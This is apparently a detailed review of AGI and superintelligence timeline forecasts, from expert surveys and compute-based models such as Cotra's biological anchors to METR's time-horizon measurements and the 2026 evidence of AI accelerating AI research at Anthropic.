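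People who think AGI is distant have less reason to make a career of AI safety and are less likely to be invited to such a summit. One critic added that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, and guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking in the field. The safety leaders may still be right. They follow AI closely, and people who concluded early that it would advance quickly may have had good reasons. But their agreement is weak evidence for their view, because sharing it helped to bring them together.

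Leaders of AI companies expect even faster progress. Murphy and colleagues summarise these leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The leaders can see unreleased systems, but they also benefit when investors believe them.

Who replies to a survey can strongly affect its combined forecast, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the two imaginary respondents from earlier, whose 50% years are 10 and 100 years away, represent two equally large groups of researchers. If everyone replies, the combined forecast is 26 years. It falls to 17 years if the first group is twice as likely to reply as the second, and rises to 46 years if the second group is twice as likely to reply as the first.

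Grace and colleagues tried to limit this effect by describing the survey only vaguely in the invitations. In 2023 they also offered $50 for taking part, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts and alarmists did not dominate the sample. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate. This may not affect the dates much, since neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's HLMI forecast in 2016.

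Forecasts varied greatly with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those with a first degree from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2046, while those with one from North America gave the same chance by 2090. The gap was still significant in 2022 and 2023. The published date of 2061 therefore depended on the mix of nationalities at two conferences, and nobody has explained why the regions differ.

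Profession seems to matter less. Toby Walsh's 2017 survey, which used a nearly identical question, found medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, compared with 2057 for the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey. Murphy and colleagues also found no systematic differences in LEAP between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Across the panel, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

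80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts by five types of expert and concludes that each group has its own weaknesses and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. All five groups had shortened their estimates in recent years. This shared shift is harder to attribute to selection bias than any single date is, although the groups read the same news and may have influenced one another.

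## Dates calculated from computing power

Some forecasters calculate a date from the growth of computing power instead of asking experts for one. They estimate how much computation a machine would need to match a person, then project the year when a developer could afford that much. They usually base the estimate on the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence.

### How growth sets the year

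Suppose that the largest AI training run of 2020 used 10²³ FLOP, and that training a human-level machine with the methods of the time would have taken 10³⁵, or 10¹² times as much. Developers can close this gap by buying more computing power or by finding algorithms that need less, and "effective compute" combines the two. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years (about 3.2 times a year), the gap closes in 24 years, in 2044. Tenfold growth every year would bring the date forward to 2032.

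| Growth in effective compute | Gap of 9 factors | Gap of 12 factors | Gap of 15 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times a year | 2038 | 2044 | 2050 |
| 5.6 times a year | 2032 | 2036 | 2040 |
| 10 times a year | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |

If the computing power required is a thousand times larger, the date moves back six years at the slowest growth rate and three at the fastest. When the gap to be closed is 12 factors of ten, switching from the slowest rate to the fastest brings the date forward by 12 years. A forecaster can therefore badly misjudge the brain's computing power and still get a reasonable date, but has much less room for error about how fast computing power grows.

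### Bostrom's hardware dates, 1998

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of this century. Bostrom made two estimates of the brain's computing power. The higher one multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. This gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which Bostrom rounded to 10¹⁷.

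The lower estimate, 10¹⁴, came from Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with robot-vision programs that detect edges and scaled the result up to the whole brain. The higher estimate is about a thousand times larger because it assumes that none of the brain's activity is redundant.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Its successors had to double that speed just over 17 times to reach 2.5 × 10¹⁷. They would reach it in 2015 at one doubling a year, or in 2024 at one every 18 months. Bostrom's dates for the lower estimate were 2004 to 2008. AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access to such a machine. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected the necessary hardware to become available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

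Bostrom's date for the software was much less certain. His "wild guess" was that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. He also thought that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, scaled poorly beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train the largest language models.

Bostrom thought superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly, partly because faster hardware would speed up the same program. If hardware speed doubled every 18 months, a program that thinks at human speed would run about a thousand times faster after 15 years. He called this "weak superintelligence", and it resembles the speed form of superintelligence in his later book.

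Hardware improved on schedule, and in 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, well above Moravec's estimate for the brain. In a postscript that year, Bostrom noted that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. In 2008 he added that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and that he had outlined a case for an early date without denying the case against it.

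### What Kurzweil dates to 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known source of the date 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts human-level AI in 2029 and gives 2045 as the date of the "Singularity", a profound transformation in human capability. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

In the 2005 calculation, a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. At that price, a trillion dollars of spending in one year would buy machines that perform 10³⁵ operations a second, a billion times as many as all human brains together. A single machine could surpass any individual person long before then, so on Kurzweil's account ASI would probably arrive before 2045 by most of the definitions that compare a machine with people.

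Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computing power by around 2020. For it to buy ten billion brains' worth by 2045, computing power per dollar would have to grow about 2.5 times a year. Genewein and colleagues put the actual rate over the past six decades at about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, Kurzweil's total for 2045 would be too high by a factor of about 400,000. Even then, the machines built that year would have about 2,500 times the computing power of humanity, though the calculation doesn't show whether that power would amount to intelligence.

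This calculation does not involve infinite growth, which the word "singularity" can also suggest. Genewein and colleagues explain that a quantity reaches infinity in a finite time only if its growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises along with the quantity. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, whose prediction method underlies AIXI, discussed that possibility for self-improving AI.

### Cotra's biological anchors, 2020

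The most detailed calculation of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, running many copies of such a model would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The model would not have to be an ASI, since millions of copies of a model no cleverer than a person might be enough.

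Cotra starts with the brain, which she estimates performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She assumes a model built with 2020 methods would be less efficient and need about 10¹⁶ FLOP a second to think at human speed. She also expects it to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

The next step is the cost of training. Larger models need more examples to learn from, and the cost of each example depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon. This is roughly how long a model must work before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. For predicting the next word it might be a second, and for learning to master a new field it might be months. The calculation is:

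training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

With 10¹³ examples of one second each, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹³, or 10²⁹ FLOP. If each example lasts a day (roughly 10⁵ seconds), it takes 10³⁴ FLOP. Cotra regarded the length of each example, called the horizon, as her biggest source of uncertainty, so she used three ranges for it. She added three other comparisons with biology and gave each of the six "anchors" a probability of being the right guide.

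| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain while growing up, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples of up to about 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
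| Evolution | Computation by all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

Cotra then reduced the probability of very low requirements, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much computation had been enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already. At the other extreme, AlphaStar's training used less computation than Cotra estimates evolution performed in one second. The program was far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which suggests that engineers can train programs much more efficiently than evolution developed animals.

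The last step is to work out when developers could afford the training run. Cotra assumed that the computation required would halve roughly every two to three years as algorithms improved, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also limited how far prices could fall and how much algorithms could improve.

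Epoch AI gives the resulting probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought that other reasonable assumptions could produce medians from 2040 to 2080. Strictly speaking, the model estimates when someone could pay for the training run. Cotra used 2050 for transformative AI as well because she guessed that unforeseen obstacles and cheaper ways of building it would roughly cancel out near the median.

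### Growth since 2020

Effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra assumed. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They also cite an estimate that algorithms improve sixfold each year, which would raise the product to 22.5.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares an assumed growth rate of 3.6 times a year with an actual rate of 10.7. Growth at the first rate would close a gap of 12 factors of ten by 2042, and growth at the second would close it by 2032. Cotra's forecasts for hardware prices and spending were fairly close. Her main error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. Measured in factors of ten, this error explains roughly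 three-quarters of the difference between the two growth rates.

Cotra said she had spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a 2020 study of the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The requirement had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not yet test their ideas on one.

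Alexander argues that the error arose because matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, with few improvements left to find, while frontier models had much more room to improve. But Genewein and colleagues report roughly threefold gains per year on the AlexNet task too, so how easy the task was may not fully explain the error.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 3.7 factors of ten above the 10²³ in the example. Algorithms improving threefold a year add another 2.4 factors over five years. Together, these gains cover 6.1 factors of ten, about half the assumed gap.

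Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If computing power for training grew only as fast as chip sales and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5 times a year. The remaining six factors of ten would then take about seven years instead of six.

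That rate may be too low for the largest training runs, because developers can concentrate chips in one place. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. But a single project can't grow faster than the total supply of chips indefinitely. Shortages of chips, power or money could also slow growth before developers close the gap.

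### Why Cotra's date moved to 2040

In 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2050. Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would only need to automate most of the work of AI research, because that would greatly speed up the rest.

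This also made short horizons more plausible. A model that writes code for AI experiments can learn from quick feedback, and might not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from predicting a different milestone.

Cotra also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as her original calculation had assumed. In the worked example, correcting such an error brings the date forward by two years at the slower growth rate and one year at the faster. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research, and deep learning had continued to improve without reaching an obvious limit.

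Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to Alexander, John Crox later put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

Alexander adds that Cotra's original forecast gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which prices and algorithms improve. Treating those rates as uncertain would have given more weight to early dates, and probably to late ones too.

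### Does more computing power mean more intelligence?

The main objection to all these calculations is that computing power does not determine what a machine can do. Blue Gene/L had more computing power than Moravec's estimate for the brain, but nobody knew how to make it think. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's method was flawed from the start, because a new approach to AI could make its estimates irrelevant. By analogy, people could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could by 1920, and that kind of progress is hard to express as a steady gain in efficiency.

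Supporters reply that computing power has predicted the performance of neural networks unusually well. Researchers have found "scaling laws", formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and to the data and computation used to train it. They can fit such a formula to small models and use it to predict the error of a larger one. Blue Gene/L had no comparable learning method to scale up, so its failure to think is weaker evidence about systems that have one. Alexander judges that these laws have mostly held since 2020 and that no new approach has overturned them.

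Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They say scaling laws have predicted performance very well over a limited range, but cite cases where simple versions break down. A gap of 12 orders of magnitude is far wider than the range over which anyone has tested these laws.

Even a perfect scaling law would not give a date. It might predict that a model trained on 10³⁵ FLOP will make 70% fewer errors than today's, but not whether that model could run a laboratory. To estimate abilities, Cotra assumes that a model with roughly the brain's computing power, trained for long enough, would have roughly the brain's abilities. Scaling laws offer much less support for this assumption than for the claim that more computation will keep improving models.

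Yudkowsky's objection also does not imply later dates. A new approach would presumably become popular because it worked better, so it could bring transformative AI sooner than scaling up the methods of 2020. Yudkowsky expected AI before 2050 for this reason.

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky acknowledged most of the weaknesses people had pointed out but still found the method useful for setting limits on plausible dates. On this reading, the calculation shows roughly when brute force might succeed if nobody finds anything better. The limit is soft, because Cotra allowed a 10% chance that even repeating evolution's computation would not be enough.

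### No brain to measure for superintelligence

The method is harder to apply to ASI, because there is no superintelligent brain whose computing power forecasters could measure. They can instead count copies of a human-level model. Under Cotra's assumptions, the computers that train the first such model could run a great many copies of it.

If better algorithms cut the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP a thousandfold, the most that Cotra allowed for that anchor, training would take 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would require about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a second. If each copy of the trained model needs 10¹⁶ FLOP a second to run at human speed, the same computers could then run about 350 million copies.

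This is thousands of times the size of the expert groups that Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to beat. If the copies could work together well enough to outperform such a group, the hardware for ASI would already exist when the first human-level model finished training. If ASI instead needs a mind of higher quality, counting copies can't show how much more computation it would take.

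## Forecasts from measured progress in AI systems

Some forecasters measure what existing AI systems can do and extend the trend. Unlike forecasts based on computing power, this method does not require a guess about how much computation human-level work takes. Forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend and which point on it counts as human-level, and either choice can move the date by years.

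### Task length

The best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% or, in a stricter version, 80%. This length is the model's "time horizon". METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* put the rate at about tenfold a year by early 2026, and predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

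To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to decide what time horizon a machine would need. The AI Futures Project estimates this for an "Automated Coder" (AC), an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland's requirement in the December 2025 model was about 125 years.

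The disagreement has little effect on the forecast date. The 80% time horizon reached three hours in April 2026. If it doubles every four months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours after 9.4 doublings, or just over three years. Reaching 125 working years takes only seven more doublings, which adds 28 months.

The shape of the curve matters much more. The AI Futures Project argues that an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the doublings must eventually speed up. A reader with a physics background replied that even a whole career contains only about ten years of programming, so a machine could be superhuman with a finite horizon and steady doublings. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing only the setting that controls this acceleration could move the AI Futures Project's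 date for an AC from 2028 to 2049.

The measurements are also becoming less reliable. Understanding AI points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it hard to put an upper limit on its time horizon. Some of the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might therefore be a statistical artefact.

Time horizons also depend heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. Much knowledge work has no quick test of success, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's graph to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers.

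### Benchmark scores and faster research

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests to score models on a common scale, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any one test. In August 2026, AI Futures Project put the best models at 161 and the rate of improvement at 15 points a year. No score on the index marks human-level ability, so forecasters have to relate its scores to something else, such as revenue or the speed of research.

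The speed of research is the most direct measure of whether an intelligence explosion has begun. Forecasters call the speed-up that AI gives workers "uplift". An uplift of 2 means that people get their work done twice as fast.

Uplift is hard to measure. METR (2026) reported in February that its experiment with software developers no longer worked well, because many refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones AI helped least, and METR thought the measured uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 was too low.

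Counting lines of code, by contrast, can overstate the uplift from AI. In July, METR (2026) considered what would follow if Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much code and had previously spent half their time coding. A standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But AI may write twice as much code as a person to do the same thing, and some of the extra code may be barely useful.

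### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model starts with a company's effective compute. A forecaster sets the level needed for an automated coder (AC). As the company approaches that level, AI does a growing share of its coding. Researchers can then test ideas sooner, so algorithms improve faster, which raises effective compute.

Once AI can do all the coding, progress depends more on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In the model, AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. A company reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone when it would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. Further gains in research taste then speed up progress towards TED-AI (AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work) and ASI.

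The length of this last stage depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves with effective compute. Kokotajlo's estimate of that rate is about 30% higher than Lifland's. Since August, the model has also included the time it takes to train a new AI system before a better algorithm becomes useful, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The model leaves out possible AI speedups to chip design and production, so Lifland manually shortens the takeoff it predicts.

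At first the model relied on time horizons to set the requirement for an AC. The August version added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives. A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, the part due to AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC:

months until AC = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

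This gives May 2028. Starting from METR's 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the date by only a year, to May 2029. The doubling time matters more. Kokotajlo based it partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026.

Revenue gives a less direct estimate. AI companies' revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so a forecaster can guess how much the leading company will earn when it has an AC and work out when that will happen. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave him similar dates. But he chose the settings for all of them, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

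### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions since it published *AI 2027*.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for an AC | Lifland's median for an AC | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, but for AGI | 2030, for a slightly stronger coder | Original forecasts |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less speed-up expected before AI can do all coding |
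| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added |

The December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, but by August 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median about two years earlier. The forecasts are also very uncertain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an AC would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive by October 2070. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029 but gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive by January 2050.

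Kokotajlo also checked his forecast against the *AI 2027* scenario. By August 2026, events had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, an AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. The comparison covers only a chosen set of measures, and some of the scenario's other predictions failed. For example, it predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

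### METR's findings at Anthropic

The evidence changed again in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

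The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Given other uncertainties, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

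Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A rough calculation gives much the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026.

Doubling the overall rate of AI progress would require a much larger speed-up for individual researchers, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If computing power and better algorithms each contributed half of past progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the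 same experiments takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the assessment, puts this figure at four to nine to allow for uncertainty. She then raises it to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12. By the same reasoning, the uplift of 2.8 in METR's July example would have sped up overall progress by only about a third. Either uplift grew very quickly between July and October, or one of the estimates is wrong.

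### How a doubled pace leads to 2027

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that all the update's forecasters now expected SAR in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, although the forecasters want companies to do so.

METR's report influenced them more than any other source, but they also tried several simple extrapolations.

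| Trend | How it leads to a date | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Continue the recent rate of progress in a straight line until AI reaches the level that SAR requires | July or September 2027 |
| Reported uplift | Continue the exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation at Anthropic | Extend a company graph of how much research work AI does at each level of independence | Late 2027 |
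| Uplift per ECI point | Each point has recently raised uplift by a larger factor than the last; extend that increase in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assume that AI can keep accelerating through better software alone, which gives superintelligence in about a year; SAR must come first | Some time in 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation includes uncertainty about its settings. For uplift per ECI point, the date is December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, so that all of the speed-up is recent.

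The first three extrapolations leave out further speed-up from automation. To include it, Lifland and colleagues ran their full model with many settings and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the median moved later, because the remaining runs had slower growth.

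This filtering makes good use of new evidence if the model is basically sound. But fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's original runs showed such a large speed-up, so the result depends on combinations of settings that he had thought unlikely. The forecasters investigated why their model had failed to predict the speed-up but reached no firm conclusion. The methods also share much of their evidence, since most use data from Anthropic. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it would be if the methods were independent.

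### Other explanations for the speed-up

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's case because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The figure of 1.7 depends on METR's judgement that most of the current acceleration is due to AI, and the reasons for that judgement are also redacted.

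The public figures are less decisive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the speed-up but says the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

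In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 because of a training method that OpenAI had used earlier. OpenAI's progress on the ECI showed a similar change in 2024, roughly doubling in pace when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, since they were not yet good enough. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued.

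A new training method would raise the rate of progress once, while a feedback loop should keep raising it. One year of noisy scores is too little to tell which explanation is right.

Staff reports are also inconclusive. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their own work. If staff always exaggerated to the same degree, a forecast based on the rate of growth would be little affected, but if they exaggerated more as they became more enthusiastic, the forecast date would be too early.

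Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, which Cotra thought the company had already crossed. Anthropic was at first more cautious, saying in a securities filing earlier that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early warning threshold by July.

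Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of its own pace. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, meaning AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both accounts could be true if research is getting harder and AI is only keeping progress steady. AI's help would still be important in that case, but it would not produce the acceleration that the 2027 forecasts require.

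### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts for 2025 and 2026 with what had happened over the previous 18 months, which gives some idea of whose judgement to trust. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

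| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
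| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annual revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd was more optimistic than most about both tests, but progress was still much faster than he predicted. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict such progress in mathematics.

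Forecasters expected some developments too late, but most were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that, when progress is steady, a test score that doubles from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20%, rather than rise only from 10% to 12%.

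### From 2026 to the 2040s

This record counts against forecasts that put human-level AI in the 2040s on the assumption that progress on tests would be slow in 2025 and 2026. But the misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because scores in mathematics and programming rose together, and a forecaster who misjudged the general trend would have missed both.

Suppose someone is evenly divided between a fast view, with superintelligence around 2030, and a slow view, with superintelligence around 2045. If recent progress had a 60% chance of happening under the fast view and a 20% chance under the slow view, seeing that progress should raise the person's confidence in the fast view from 50% to 75%, leaving 25% for the slow view.

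The record is even less useful for judging a slow view that expected AI to do well on tests. Someone might have predicted rapid gains in mathematics and coding, little effect on the economy by 2026, and a long wait for AI to master the remaining skills. That view fits the last 18 months as well as the fast view does, so the results give no reason to prefer either.

The forecast of SAR in 2027 will test the two views sooner than any forecast for the 2040s. All five simple extrapolations will have failed if development continues without a deliberate slowdown and AI companies still need their best researchers at the end of 2028. If SAR arrives in 2027, people who hold the slow view will have to explain why superintelligence should take another fifteen years or more.

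## Bottlenecks and deliberate delay as grounds for later dates

Someone can accept that AI improved quickly up to 2026 and still expect superintelligence in the 2040s or later. Progress might meet an obstacle that recent trends don't reveal, or people might decide to slow it down. Any delay in reaching human-level AI, or in getting from there to superintelligence, directly pushes the date back, while slow adoption of AI in the economy does so only if it leaves developers short of money.

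### Money, chips and data before human-level AI

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, formerly a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that AI would take about 20 years to automate all remote work, which puts the median around 2045. He gave it about a 30% chance of happening within ten years. This milestone is a form of human-level AI, and Erdil doesn't expect superintelligence to come much sooner, because he doubts that AI could get far ahead in research while it still can't do other office jobs. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, he and Tamay Besiroglu, whose timeline also runs to 2045 or later, are nonetheless convinced that explosive economic growth will come, and they founded a company to automate all work.

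Erdil's main evidence is revenue. If AI did all remote work, he reasons, the industry would earn roughly what remote workers earn now, about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had risen by a fairly steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years. Erdil thinks growth will be somewhere in between, with the percentage rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling took a year, the fifth would take about four. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and then its growth slowed tenfold.

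So far, AI revenue hasn't slowed in this way. In April 2025, Erdil put the whole industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning $100 billion a year. That counts against his curve, but fifteen months of growth can't rule out a slowdown in the 2030s.

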